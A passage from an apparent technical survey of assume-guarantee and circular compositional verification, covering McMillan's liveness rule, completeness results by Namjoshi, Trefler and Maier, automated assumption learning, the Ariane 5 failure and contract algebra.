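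The restriction on waiting also excludes some designs that would work. Alur and Henzinger give the example of two transparent latches connected in a loop, with opposite control signals. A transparent latch is a storage element that passes its input straight through when its control signal is on and holds its old value when the signal is off. Only one latch passes data through at any moment, so an instantaneous loop never forms. But the language's test checks only which variables might wait for which, regardless of the control signals' values, so it forbids the circuit. To model it, Alur and Henzinger gave each latch a delay of one round, repeated the rounds until the values stopped changing, and treated the whole series as a single clock cycle.

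### Dating a promise instead of its fulfilment

Alur and Henzinger's rule fails when the descriptions include liveness. In their counterexample, one check proves that x equals 1 infinitely often if y does, and the other proves that y does if x does, but the combined system guarantees neither. They repaired the rule by allowing liveness assumptions in only one direction. The prover first derives all of Q2 from P2 and the safety part of Q1, then all of Q1 from P1 and all of Q2.

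According to Abadi and Lamport, Stark's 1985 method required provers to avoid circular reasoning altogether. But in some systems no component can be verified first, because each relies on another. In a processor with two execution units, an instruction in unit A sometimes waits for a result from unit B, and sometimes an instruction in B waits for a result from A. To prove that A always eventually produces its results, the prover has to assume that B does, and vice versa.

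In 1999, McMillan found a way to do this in *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness*. Consider the promise "if a request is waiting now, it eventually gets an answer". The answer may come at any point in the future, but in a given infinite run the promise is either true or false at time 0, at time 1, and so on, even though an observer at that time could not tell which. If the promise ever fails, there is therefore a first time at which it fails, and the first-failure argument can use that time.

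McMillan's rule applies to a set of properties, each of which the prover wants to establish at every time. The prover first puts the properties in a well-founded order, which is an order in which no chain of earlier and earlier items goes on for ever. To prove a property p at time t, the prover may then use two kinds of assumption:

- any property in the set, including p itself, at all times before t;
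- at time t itself, only properties that come before p in the order.

Let Δ be the properties that the prover assumes before time t, and let Θ be those members of Δ that the prover also assumes at time t. McMillan expresses the check for p as the temporal formula

¬(Δ U (Θ ∧ ¬p))

where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". In words, it never happens that everything in Δ holds until a moment at which everything in Θ holds and p fails. A model checker can test this formula automatically when the part of the system under examination has finitely many states. If every property passes its check, all of them hold at all times.

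To see why, suppose that some property fails. Let t be the earliest time at which any property fails, and let p be a property that fails at t while none before it in the order does. Everything the prover assumed about times before t was true, because nothing had failed yet. Everything it assumed about time t was also true, because those assumptions concern only properties before p in the order, and none of them fails at t. So the check for p must have failed, which contradicts the premise. The order is needed to handle simultaneous failures, which spoiled the argument for x = y and y = x.

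The rule still gives the right answer for the two copying processes. At time 0 there are no earlier times, and in any order one of the two promises comes first. If C's comes first, for example, the prover would have to show that c eventually equals 1 without assuming anything about d, which is impossible.

The sets Δ and Θ are easy to confuse. The formal statement of the theorem in McMillan's paper swaps their requirements, although the surrounding explanation gives them correctly. Taken literally, the printed theorem would let a prover assume p at time t to prove p at time t, and so prove anything.

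### An instruction that always finishes

McMillan applied the rule to a processor design based on Tomasulo's algorithm, which lets a processor execute instructions as soon as their inputs are ready, even if that is out of program order. Each instruction waits for its inputs, or operands, in a slot called a reservation station. If an operand is not available yet, the station stores a tag identifying the station whose instruction will produce it. When both operands have arrived, an execution unit performs the calculation and broadcasts the result with the tag of the instruction's station. Any station waiting for that tag copies the result, and the station that produced it becomes free.

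Suppose station 1 holds an addition, and then a multiplication that needs the sum enters station 2. Station 2 has to wait for station 1. Later, station 1 may hold a new instruction that needs the product, and has to wait for station 2. A prover therefore has no fixed order in which to verify the stations.

McMillan wanted to prove that every instruction eventually finishes, and divided the proof into two lemmas:

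- **Operands:** if a station holds an instruction at time t, each of its operands eventually arrives.
- **Results:** if a station holds an instruction at time t, its result eventually appears and the station becomes free.

The operand lemma and the result lemma depend on each other. The multiplication's operand arrives only if the addition produces a result, and the addition produces a result only if its own operands arrive.

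The design breaks this circle because an instruction that produces a value always enters the machine at least one time unit before an instruction that needs it. *The circular compositional proof*, a page from a tutorial on McMillan's SMV software, explains that if the consumer's station is occupied at time t, the producer's station must have been occupied earlier. The operand lemma at time t therefore needs the result lemma only up to time t − 1. The result lemma at time t can use the operand lemma at the same time t, because the operand lemma comes first in the order. Each trip around the circle thus goes back at least one time unit, and the chain must stop because time starts at 0.

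In SMV, the user supplies the lemmas and a graph that shows which lemma uses which. The user also marks the links that involve a delay of one time unit. The graph may contain loops, but every loop must include at least one delayed link.

McMillan then made the checks small enough for a computer. Checking the operand lemma only requires following one value at a time, from a producing station through a register to a consuming station. With n stations and n registers there are n³ combinations, but because the stations are all alike and so are the registers, only two cases remain. The producer and consumer are the same station in one case and different stations in the other. In each case, the software ignores all the other stations and registers.

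The proof of the result lemma needed a separate case for each execution unit that could perform the calculation. The processor has not yet chosen a unit when an instruction enters its station, so McMillan defined the cases by the unit to which the station would later issue the instruction.

This left five checks, none with more than 20 state variables. The whole verification took 3.2 seconds on a 233 MHz Pentium II. It covers designs with any number of registers, reservation stations and execution units, whereas a direct search of the complete processor would cover only one size at a time.

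The proof also assumes that the arbiters, the circuits that choose between instructions competing for the same resource, are fair. An instruction that an arbiter passed over forever would never finish. The two lemmas do not show that the instructions' results are correct, which McMillan proved separately, and they set no limit on how long an instruction may take.

### The order behind the circle

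In *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, Rushby (2001) describes the same pattern outside processor design, in the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for fault-tolerant computer networks. The computers have to keep their clocks synchronised and agree on which of them currently belong to the group. Each task depends on the other, but synchronisation in round t depends on membership in round t − 1, which depends on synchronisation in round t − 2, and so on back to the start. Rushby proposed this as an application for McMillan's rule but had not yet carried it out.

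Rushby and several colleagues checked the rule itself by machine, using a proof system called PVS. They treated the case of two components, each of which must satisfy its property at time t if the other's property has held at all earlier times. Their first attempt was long and difficult, and Rushby reports that other groups had apparently spent months on similar work without success. The final proof is a few lines long. Its main step is strong induction, which proves a statement for time t by assuming it holds for every earlier time. The proof shows that the two-component rule is sound, although the rule is also incomplete.

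Proofs of this kind share an induction argument. Maier (2003), in *A Lattice-Theoretic Framework For Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, carried it out once in an abstract setting, using a general version of the requirement that components cannot block. Several known circular rules follow as special cases, including rules for Moore machines, whose outputs depend only on their stored state and so cannot respond to an input in the same instant. Maier notes that engineers often find circular rules useful because concurrent systems tend to contain many similar parts that depend on one another in similar ways.

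The circularity is also partly a matter of presentation. In *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods*, Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) showed how to translate circular proofs about properties in linear temporal logic into non-circular ones, and vice versa. Each sound circular rule described here has a well-founded order, of steps, subrounds or dated promises, in which the prover proves every assumption before relying on it for a guarantee.

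## 2000 to 2015: whether suitable assumptions exist, and how to find them

Even a sound circular rule may be incomplete. Namjoshi and Trefler, in work that first appeared in 2000, showed this with two processes that juggle four tokens. Process M1 has a left hand l1 and a right hand r1, and M2 has l2 and r2. Each variable is true when its hand holds a token. At every step, each process moves the token in its left hand to its right hand, and its left hand catches whatever the other process's right hand has thrown. All four hands hold tokens at the start, so they always will.

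Suppose an engineer wants to prove only that both left hands are always full, and uses a rule based on McMillan's. To check M1, the engineer may assume that l1 and l2 have been true so far. But the next value of l1 is the current value of r2, and the engineer has made no assumption about r2. If r2 is false at the start, l1 becomes false one step later, so the check on M1 fails. The check on M2 fails in the same way. The engineer can't add other assumptions, because the rule allows only the properties on the list to be proved.

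Every check succeeds if the list also includes "r1 is always true" and "r2 is always true". Statements like these, which the proof needs but the engineer did not set out to prove, are called auxiliary assertions. Invariants often have to be strengthened in the same way to make them inductive.

Abadi and Lamport's composition theorem lets the engineer choose assumptions freely, but Namjoshi and Trefler found that it is incomplete too. In their example, one process makes y true infinitely often, and the other copies y into x at every step, so x is also true infinitely often. Proving this requires the copying process to assume that y is true infinitely often. This is a liveness assumption, and in practice the theorem allows only safety assumptions.

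### A rule with room for extra assertions

Namjoshi and Trefler designed a circular rule that avoids both problems. Let q ▷ p mean that at every moment, p holds if q has held at all earlier moments. To prove that g1 and g2 always hold when M1 and M2 run together, the engineer picks two auxiliary assertions, h1 and h2, and checks each process separately (⇒ means "implies"):

- **Check on M1:** (h2 ∧ g2) ▷ ((h2 ⇒ g1) ∧ h1)
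- **Check on M2:** (h1 ∧ g1) ▷ ((h1 ⇒ g2) ∧ h2)

For the jugglers, g1 and g2 are l1 and l2, and h1 and h2 are r1 and r2. At the first moment, the two checks establish h1 and h2 without any assumption, because there are no earlier moments. Then g1 follows from h2 ⇒ g1, and g2 follows from h1 ⇒ g2. The same steps work at each later moment, because all four statements have held until then.

The rule is sound, and it is complete in that suitable assertions exist whenever the conclusion is true. These assertions need to mention only the variables that the two processes share. However, the completeness proof uses an h1 that describes everything M1 can do at its interface with M2, and an h2 that does the same for M2. Using assertions that large might save no work. Similarly, Namjoshi and Trefler call the non-circular rule "in some sense, trivially complete" because the assumption can be a complete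 description of the other component.

The two copying processes, C and D, show how Namjoshi and Trefler turn a circular proof into a non-circular one. Whatever D does, C satisfies the statement "at every moment, c is 0 if d has been 0 at all earlier moments." The engineer can use this statement as the assumption in the rule with one assumption. The engineer then checks that D, together with the statement, keeps both variables at 0. This check needs an induction over time, so the proof still relies on induction even though the rule is no longer circular.

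In the other direction, suppose a non-circular proof shows that M1 satisfies h and that M2 satisfies the goal g if h holds. This proof fits the circular rule with h as h1, g as g2, and "true" as the other two, after a small adjustment because h and g describe whole runs. The proof for M1 then assumes nothing about M2.

### Maier's theorem

Namjoshi and Trefler's rule requires an engineer to invent new assertions for each pair of components. Suppose instead that the engineer has already done the two checks of the plain circular rule, p2 ∧ s1 ≤ p1 and p1 ∧ s2 ≤ p2, and wants to use a side condition to decide whether the conclusion follows, without examining both systems together.

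Maier proved in 2003 that a compositional circular rule cannot be both sound and complete. Maier calls a rule compositional if its premises never combine the two systems and its side condition uses only "and", "or" and "not" to connect the answers to finitely many yes-or-no questions. Each question may mention any of the properties but at most one system.

To see why, suppose an alarm sounds only if both components permit it. Component Quiet permits no alarm, component A permits only alarm A, and component B permits only alarm B. Let p1 and p2 both be "no alarm ever sounds". Both premises hold for every pair of components, because each check assumes the property being proved. The table shows whether the conclusion is true for each pair.

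| First component | With Quiet | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | true | true | true |
| A | true | false | true |
| B | true | true | false |

A sound and complete side condition must hold for the seven pairs marked "true" and fail for the two marked "false". Suppose it includes only one question about the first component. The question has two possible answers and there are three components, so at least two components have the same answer. Suppose these are A and B, and let the second component be B. The side condition must hold for A with B and fail for B with B, but its result is the same for both pairs because they differ only in the first component, where the answer is the same. The rule is therefore unsound if the condition holds for both pairs and incomplete if it fails for both. The same argument applies if Quiet and A, or Quiet and B, have the same answer.

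A rule that uses more questions still fails once there are enough kinds of alarm. With r questions about the first component there are at most 2^r different sets of answers, so Quiet and 2^r components with different alarms are enough to make the rule fail. A rule with ten questions, for example, fails once there are 1,024 kinds of alarm.

The theorem assumes, among other things, that the behaviours of a combined system are those that both components allow. This fits many models of concurrent systems, but not those in which two copies of a component running side by side can do something that one copy cannot. The setting must also contain infinitely many components like A and B, such that every pair has the same set of behaviours in common. Sets of runs meet this requirement if at least two different events can occur. If only finitely many components were possible, a long enough list of questions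 could identify each one, and the theorem would not apply.

The number of possible answers must also be finite. The question "which alarms does this component permit?" has infinitely many. Comparing the answers for two components would always give the right result, but in a real system that could mean comparing complete descriptions of both components, which is what the engineer wanted to avoid.

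Maier applied the theorem to known rules, including one for Moore machines with the side condition that no two machines control the same output variable. Because there are finitely many variables, this condition can be checked with finitely many questions about each machine. The rule is sound, so by the theorem it forbids some correct circular arguments.

### The non-blocking condition

A sound and complete rule exists if the side condition may refer to the combined system. In a second work from 2003, Maier says that two properties block each other in a system if some run satisfies both up to a certain step and then violates both at that step. The rule's side condition, non-blockingness, is that no run does this.

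The first-failure argument then applies, because at the step of any first failure one property would still hold, and the premise that assumes it would imply the other. Completeness is even easier to prove, because if the combined system has both properties, no run violates either, so no run can violate both at once.

Two components that both permit alarm A fail the condition, because the alarm violates p1 and p2 at the same moment. A and B together satisfy it because their combination has no run with an alarm, but finding that out requires examining the combination. Maier also shows that no algorithm can decide the condition in general.

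Maier gives two compositional versions, both sound. Applying them to the seven pairs for which the conclusion is true shows how much completeness each loses.

| Where the two properties must not block each other | Refers to the combined system? | Correct pairs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| In the combined system | Yes | 7 of 7 |
| In at least one component on its own | No | 5 of 7 |
| In any conceivable system | No | 0 of 7 |

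The middle version allows every pair that includes Quiet but forbids A with B, because each permits an alarm on its own. The last version refers only to the properties, and it fails here because a system that sounds an alarm is conceivable. It is still useful when the components do not exist yet. Maier proved that it holds exactly when the two circular premises justify the conclusion for every possible pair of components.

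### Why the two results are compatible

Namjoshi and Trefler's rule is sound and complete, but it never combines the two systems. It even works for the pair on which the yes-or-no questions failed. Let h1 be "alarm B is not sounding" and h2 be "alarm A is not sounding". Component A never permits alarm B, so it satisfies h1 whatever component B does. If h2 also holds, no alarm is sounding. The check on B works the same way.

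The two results use different meanings of "complete". Maier's theorem concerns whether a conclusion follows from a fixed set of premises, which Maier calls forward reasoning. Namjoshi and Trefler ask whether some choice of assertions would prove a true conclusion, which is backward reasoning. In the example, whoever chose h1 and h2 already knew which alarm each component rules out. A pair with alarms C and D would need different assertions, and there is no limit to how many assertions different pairs may require.

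Maier drew this connection explicitly. The theorem implies that any compositional circular rule that is sound and complete for backward reasoning must use auxiliary assertions. Such a rule makes each check smaller, but someone has to search for the assertions.

### Learning an assumption from counterexamples

For many years people searched for suitable assumptions by hand. *You assume, we guarantee* (Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani, 1998) reports that when its authors tried assume-guarantee reasoning on large problems, success depended critically on constructing suitable simplified models of the components. In 2003, Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu automated the search for the assumption in the single-assumption rule. *Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) describes the framework that grew out of this work. The framework starts with a rough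 assumption and uses counterexamples to refine it.

The method relies on L*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. L* learns a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that accepts some sequences of events and rejects the rest. It uses two kinds of queries, which check whether a particular sequence belongs to the target and whether a proposed automaton is correct. In this method, a model checker answers both.

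This example is adapted from *Automated Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Abd Elkader, 2016). Two components, In and Out, exchange two messages, "send" and "ack" (acknowledgement). A message occurs only when both components are ready for it.

- **In** takes in an item, sends it, waits for an ack and starts again. If an ack arrives before In has taken in an item, In malfunctions and may send any number of times.
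- **Out** waits for a send, delivers the item, sends an ack and starts again. If a second send arrives after the delivery but before the ack, Out malfunctions and may send any number of acks.

The required property, Order, is that sends and acks alternate, beginning with a send. Neither component satisfies Order in every environment. The goal is to find an assumption about the messages under which In satisfies Order, and which Out satisfies by itself. The loop works as follows:

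1. The learner picks short sequences of messages, and the model checker tests whether In could violate Order while following each one. The sequence "send" is harmless. The sequence "ack" is harmful, because In accepts it at the start.
2. The learner proposes an automaton that fits all the answers so far.
3. The model checker checks In against Order under the proposed assumption. If this fails, the assumption allows a harmful sequence, which the learner must exclude.
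4. The model checker checks Out against the assumption. If this succeeds, the proof is finished.
5. If it fails, Out can produce a sequence that the assumption forbids. The model checker tests this sequence on In. If In violates Order, the system has a real error. If not, the assumption was too strict, and the learner returns to step 1 knowing that it must allow the sequence.

On this system, the loop takes three rounds.

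| Round | Proposed assumption | Check on In | Check on Out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acks never occur | Succeeds | Fails on: send, ack |
| 2 | There is at least one send before the first ack and between any two acks | Succeeds | Fails on: send, send, ack, ack |
| 3 | As in round 2, but anything may happen after two sends in a row | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Both counterexamples are harmless. The first is the normal exchange. In cannot follow the second past the first send, because it then waits for an ack. The third proposal is the weakest assumption that works, meaning it allows every sequence that is harmless to In. The loop often stops before reaching the weakest assumption. It always stops eventually, because each new proposal has more states than the one before and none has more than the weakest assumption.

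### Learning two assumptions at once

The final assumption in the example has three states, one of which exists only to cover what happens after two sends in a row. Two sends in a row never happen when In and Out run together, but the non-circular rule still requires that state because the assumption must cover everything Out could do in any environment.

In 2015, Abd Elkader and colleagues were the first to fully automate a circular rule. The rule has three premises and uses two assumptions, g1 and g2. The notation g2 ▷ g1 means that every sequence of messages that satisfies g2 up to one step satisfies g1 up to the next.

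- **Premise 1:** M1 satisfies g2 ▷ g1.
- **Premise 2:** M2 satisfies g1 ▷ g2.
- **Premise 3:** Any sequence that satisfies both g1 and g2 satisfies the required property P.
- **Conclusion:** M1 and M2 running together satisfy P.

For the example, the method finds two assumptions with two states each. The first, g1, is that two sends never occur in a row. The second, g2, is that every odd-numbered message is a send. Together they imply Order, because the first message must be a send, the second cannot be another send and so must be an ack, the third must be a send, and so on.

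In satisfies premise 1 because it sends twice in a row only after an unexpected ack, and by then g2 has failed. Out satisfies premise 2 because it sends extra acks only after two sends in a row, and by then g1 has failed. Each assumption describes what a component does while the other behaves properly, so neither has to cover the malfunctions.

Finding the two assumptions is harder than finding one, because a counterexample may not show which of them is wrong. Suppose M1 can produce a sequence σ followed by a message m. If g2 allows σ but g1 forbids σ followed by m, premise 1 fails. Either g2 must forbid σ or g1 must allow σ followed by m. Abd Elkader records this choice as a constraint. A SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a set of logical conditions, then finds the pair with the fewest states that meets all the constraints so far. The process repeats until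 all three premises hold or a counterexample turns out to be a real error. On Abd Elkader's version of the example, this took seven rounds.

Like Namjoshi and Trefler's rule, this one is complete because g1 and g2 can be full descriptions of the components as seen at the interface. The method searches for the smallest pair to avoid such descriptions. In the toy example, the two assumptions have four states in total, one more than the single learned assumption. But in all 14 tests on larger models, the circular method's total was smaller. The table shows the largest version of each of three systems and the smallest version of the gas station. The time limit was 1,800 seconds.

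| System | States in g1 and g2 | Time, circular rule | States in the single assumption | Time, non-circular rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas station, 3 customers | 3 and 3 | 26 s | More than 351 | Did not finish |
| User interface, 5 event handlers | 2 and 2 | 34 s | 122 | 33 s |
| Client and server, 9 clients | 10 and 2 | 250 s | 2,816 | 725 s |
| NASA rover, 4 users sharing resources | 9 and 2 | 1,221 s | More than 1,210 | Did not finish |

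Small assumptions did not always make checking easier. For the user interface, the largest check covered 258,456 states under the circular rule and 138,537 under the non-circular rule. The times for the rover also rose, from 35 seconds with three users to 1,221 seconds with four.

### Whether splitting the check pays

These experiments compare two ways of splitting a check, but they don't show whether splitting is better than checking the whole system at once. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008), in *Breaking up is hard to do*, tested this using automatically generated assumptions. For a set of systems and properties, they tried every way of dividing each system into two parts, and they ran the experiment with two verification tools, FLAVERS and LTSA. They then enlarged the systems by adding copies of repeated tasks, to see whether splitting would succeed at sizes where checking the whole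 system failed.

Splitting a system into components allowed larger systems to be checked than checking the whole system at once in only a few cases, and in those cases the largest system it could handle was only a few sizes larger. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke call these results discouraging.

The study's design favored splitting in one respect. A system with ten parts can be divided in two in 511 ways, or 1,022 if it matters which half the assumption describes. The study could look for the best division, whereas an engineer would normally have to choose one in advance, so if even the best rarely helps, a typical one will help less.

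However, the study provides little evidence about assumptions that people write. McMillan's processor proof covered every size at once because a person chose the lemmas and used the similarity between the stations. A tool that learns an assumption for one fixed size cannot use that kind of insight.

Splitting may also fail to help for a theoretical reason. Maier cites results by Kupferman and Vardi on how hard it is to check a single component against a contract written in temporal logic. Checking the guarantee alone may take only polynomial time. Adding an assumption can make the problem as hard as any that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, or even with exponential memory, depending on the logic. All known methods for such problems take at least exponential time in the worst case. Kupferman and Vardi named this the assumption-explosion problem, because assumptions can bring back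 the growth that splitting was meant to remove.

Much of the later work therefore tried to make the assumptions smaller, and one way is to leave out messages. The original learning method included every message at the interface, whether or not the property depended on it. Abd Elkader describes a 2006 case study by Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou in which a smaller set was enough to prove the property, and splitting the system then did better than checking it whole by an order of magnitude. In 2007, two groups automated the choice of messages. One method starts with a few and adds others when a false counterexample shows that they matter. The other collects all the false counterexamples found so far and computes the smallest set of messages that rules them out.

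In *Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning by Abstraction Refinement*, Bobaru, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou changed the form of the assumptions instead. L* produces deterministic automata, in which the messages so far always determine the current state. A non-deterministic automaton that accepts the same message sequences can be exponentially smaller. Their method starts with a coarse summary of one component, which may be non-deterministic, and splits the summary's states only when needed to rule out a false counterexample.

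Other researchers automated the choice of where to divide the system. The best division may depend on the rule as well as the system. For the user interface, Abd Elkader had reused a division that earlier studies had found best for learning a single assumption, but suspected that it was not the best for the circular rule.

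## 1996 to 2018: contracts as engineering documents

Engineers can agree on an assumption and then lose track of it. This happened with Ariane 5, a European rocket that broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996.

### An assumption that was true of Ariane 4

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's attitude and movements. Its software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One part aligned the sensors before launch and calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which is related to horizontal velocity. It converted this from a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the value exceeded that limit and the conversion failed. The unit shut down, as its specification required after any software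 error. A backup unit with the same software had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The alignment software had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it ran until about 40 seconds into the flight so that engineers could quickly resume an interrupted countdown, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need this feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

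The software therefore relied on the assumption that the horizontal bias would fit into 16 bits during those 40 seconds. The assumption held for Ariane 4, whose trajectory kept the value below the limit with some margin. On Ariane 5, horizontal velocity built up five times as fast.

The developers knew that conversions could fail, and they protected four of the seven variables they found to be at risk. A target of 80% for the computer's maximum workload discouraged them from protecting all seven, and they believed that the other three, including the horizontal bias, were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Project partners at several levels made this decision together. The source code did not mention the reason for it, and the Board concluded that the volume of project documents had in effect hidden the assumption from outside reviewers.

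Several groups could have caught the error. The unit's supplier could have fed it simulated signals for an Ariane 5 flight, but the partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. The prime contractor simulated many complete flights, but used software models instead of the real units, partly because the units were already considered fully qualified. Reviewers from all the main partners did not fully analyse the limits of the alignment software. When investigators later ran the software with the trajectory of the lost flight, it failed in the same way.

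The engineers had shown that the assumption held in one environment, but nobody checked it again when the software moved to another. The backup unit gave no protection because it relied on the same assumption. The Board recommended that the project identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it receives, and check each one against the restrictions on the equipment's use.

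### Design by contract

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, blamed the accident on reusing a module without a precise specification. Meyer had created Eiffel, a programming language built around design by contract. In Eiffel, programmers write Hoare's preconditions and postconditions into the code of each routine. The caller is responsible for meeting the precondition, and the routine for meeting the postcondition. Programmers can also state an invariant, a condition that must hold whenever an object is not in the middle of an operation. The compiler can turn all of these into checks that run with the program, so violations show up during testing.

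For Ariane, Jézéquel and Meyer proposed a precondition that the horizontal bias must not exceed a maximum. They argued that any competent team would have checked whether every call met this condition, and would have discovered that Ariane 5 did not meet it. They concluded that a contract would "probably" have prevented the crash. They expected the contract to help mainly during reviews, because the project would probably have switched the checks off during flight to save computing time.

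Garlington (1997), who developed flight-control software at Lockheed Martin, disagreed in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, pointing out that the Ariane developers thought an overflow improbable and so might never have written the precondition. The proposed precondition was also wrong, because it applied to a value that was already an integer. The failure occurred during the conversion from floating point to integer, so the program would have failed before reaching the check. The precondition also set no lower limit, although a large negative value would have caused the same failure. Above all, reviewers could not have evaluated even a correct precondition without the Ariane 5 trajectory, which the partners had left out of the specification. A realistic test of the complete system would have exposed the fault without any contract.

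In a commentary published by the University of Bielefeld (1998), Peter Ladkin agreed with Garlington that this was an error in the requirements. But he thought programmers should always state such limits explicitly, and that a language should force them to, because safety examiners would then at least see the question. That seems the fairest verdict. With a written assumption, reviewers would have known what to check, but they would still have needed the trajectory to check it.

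Other researchers used contracts to organise a whole project. Ben-Hafaiedh, Graf and Quinton (2010), in *A Contract Framework for Reasoning about Safety and Progress*, treat contracts as design constraints that engineers maintain throughout a system's life. They first write a contract for the complete system, then divide the system into components and write a contract for each. They then prove that any components satisfying these contracts will together satisfy the system's contract. They can do this before the components exist, and then give each contract to a different supplier. The proof may be circular, so the framework requires the underlying theory to meet a condition that makes circular reasoning sound.

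### Interface automata

Before suppliers start work, engineers may want to know whether two components can work together at all. De Alfaro and Henzinger addressed this question in *Interface Automata* (2001). An interface automaton specifies which inputs a component accepts in each state and which outputs it may send. Omitting an input from a state expresses the assumption that the environment will not send it then. Alur and Henzinger's reactive modules, by contrast, must be able to respond to any input.

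For example, suppose a messaging component tries to send each message over a network and tries once more if the first attempt fails. It reports "ok" if either attempt succeeds and "fail" if both fail. A second component, the user, hands it messages and accepts only "ok" in return. When the two are connected, they can reach an error state in which the messaging component reports "fail" and the user cannot accept it.

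De Alfaro and Henzinger count two components as compatible if some environment lets them work together without reaching an error. This pair is compatible because it avoids errors on any network that never fails twice on the same message. A stricter test would reject the pair because an error is possible.

An algorithm finds this condition by working backwards from the error states. It removes every state from which the components could reach an error through their own actions, whatever the environment did. The two components are compatible if their starting state remains. In the example, the algorithm removes the state that follows a second failure, because the messaging component will then report "fail" by itself. The state that follows the first failure remains, because the second attempt may succeed. The resulting description of the pair includes a new assumption that, after one failure,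 the network will not fail again on that message. Whoever supplies the network still has to discharge this assumption.

### Contracts as pairs of sets

By the 2010s there were many theories of contracts and interfaces. Benveniste, Damm and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, brought them into a common mathematical framework. Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, restate the version for assume-guarantee contracts, in which components, assumptions and guarantees are all sets of behaviours. The notation is as follows:

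- A ∩ B contains the behaviours that are in both A and B.
- A ∪ B contains those that are in at least one of them.
- ¬A contains those that are not in A.
- A ⊆ B means that every behaviour in A is also in B.

A contract is a pair (A, G) of an assumption and a guarantee. A component M implements the contract if every behaviour of M that satisfies the assumption also satisfies the guarantee, written M ∩ A ⊆ G. This condition is equivalent to M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, so the contract (A, G ∪ ¬A), called the saturated form, has the same implementations as the original. The saturated guarantee explicitly allows any behaviour that violates the assumption.

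For example, a temperature sensor assumes that the true temperature t is between −10 and 50 degrees Celsius, and guarantees that its reading m is within 0.5 degrees of t. In saturated form, the guarantee is that either t is outside that range or m is within 0.5 degrees of t.

A contract (A, G) refines another contract (A′, G′) if it meets two conditions:

- **It assumes no more:** A′ ⊆ A.
- **It promises no less:** G ∪ ¬A ⊆ G′ ∪ ¬A′.

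An engineer can replace a component with any implementation of a contract that refines the original contract. Suppose a new sensor works from −20 to 60 degrees, with an error of at most 0.5 degrees when t is between −10 and 50, and at most 2 degrees elsewhere. Its contract refines the old one even though the sensor may be wrong by 2 degrees at 55 degrees, because the old contract guarantees nothing at that temperature. An engineer who compared the guarantees without saturating them would wrongly reject the new sensor. A third sensor has an error of at most 0.1 degrees but works only from 5 to 35 degrees, so its contract assumes more than the old one and does not refine it.

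### Computing what a sensor and a controller assume together

Now a heating controller uses the original sensor's reading, m. The controller assumes that m is between 0 and 40, and guarantees that the heater is on when m is below 18 and off when m is above 22. What do the sensor and controller together assume about the true temperature?

For contracts (A1, G1) and (A2, G2), the composition has this guarantee and assumption:

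- **Guarantee:** (G1 ∪ ¬A1) ∩ (G2 ∪ ¬A2)
- **Assumption:** (A1 ∩ A2) ∪ (A1 ∩ ¬G1) ∪ (A2 ∩ ¬G2)

The composite guarantee is that both components keep their contracts. The first part of the composite assumption is that both original assumptions hold. The other two parts contain behaviours in which a component breaks its guarantee even though its assumption holds. The composite assumption allows these behaviours because the environment is not responsible for the failure.

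This formula contains m, which the sensor controls. The environment controls only t, so the engineer needs the values of t for which the formula holds whatever the sensor and controller do. At 20 degrees, a working sensor gives a reading between 19.5 and 20.5, which the controller accepts. Any other reading breaks the sensor's guarantee and so falls under the second part of the assumption. But at 39.8 degrees, a working sensor may read 40.2. The controller's assumption then fails, although no component has broken its contract. The pair's assumption must therefore exclude 39.8 degrees.

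Every reading from t − 0.5 to t + 0.5 must lie between 0 and 40, so t must be between 0.5 and 39.5. This range is within the sensor's own limits of −10 and 50, so the composite assumption is 0.5 ≤ t ≤ 39.5. Copying the controller's limits of 0 and 40 would have been wrong by half a degree at each end.

Within that range, the heater is on whenever the true temperature is below 17.5 degrees, because the reading is then below 18. It is off whenever the true temperature is above 22.5 degrees, because the reading is then above 22. Between those temperatures the heater may be on or off.

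The same formula shows how the algebra treats circular contracts. Take the earlier components X and Y, each of which guarantees that its own variable is 0 if the other's is. The composite guarantees only that x is 0 exactly when y is 0, and its assumption allows every case except the one in which both are non-zero. The environment is therefore responsible for ruling out that case, but it can't do so if it controls neither x nor y. The algebra alone doesn't prove that both variables are 0. An engineer needs an argument about time for that, such as the first-failure argument.

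Conjunction combines two contracts for the same component, whereas composition applies to two components. Suppose one engineer writes the sensor's accuracy contract, and another requires a reading every 100 milliseconds if the supply voltage is between 3.0 and 3.6 volts. The conjunction is (A1 ∪ A2, (G1 ∪ ¬A1) ∩ (G2 ∪ ¬A2)), so each guarantee applies whenever its own assumption holds. At 60 degrees with a supply voltage in range, the readings may be inaccurate but must still arrive on time. Merging instead uses A1 ∩ A2 as the assumption and requires both guarantees only when both assumptions hold, so the readings could also be late at 60 degrees.

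An operation called the quotient gives the contract of a missing component. Suppose the heater must be on below 17 degrees and off above 23, and the true temperature is always between 1 and 39. With the original sensor, the missing controller must handle readings from 0.5 to 39.5. It must turn the heater on when the reading is below 17.5 and off when it is above 22.5.

### Software for calculating with contracts

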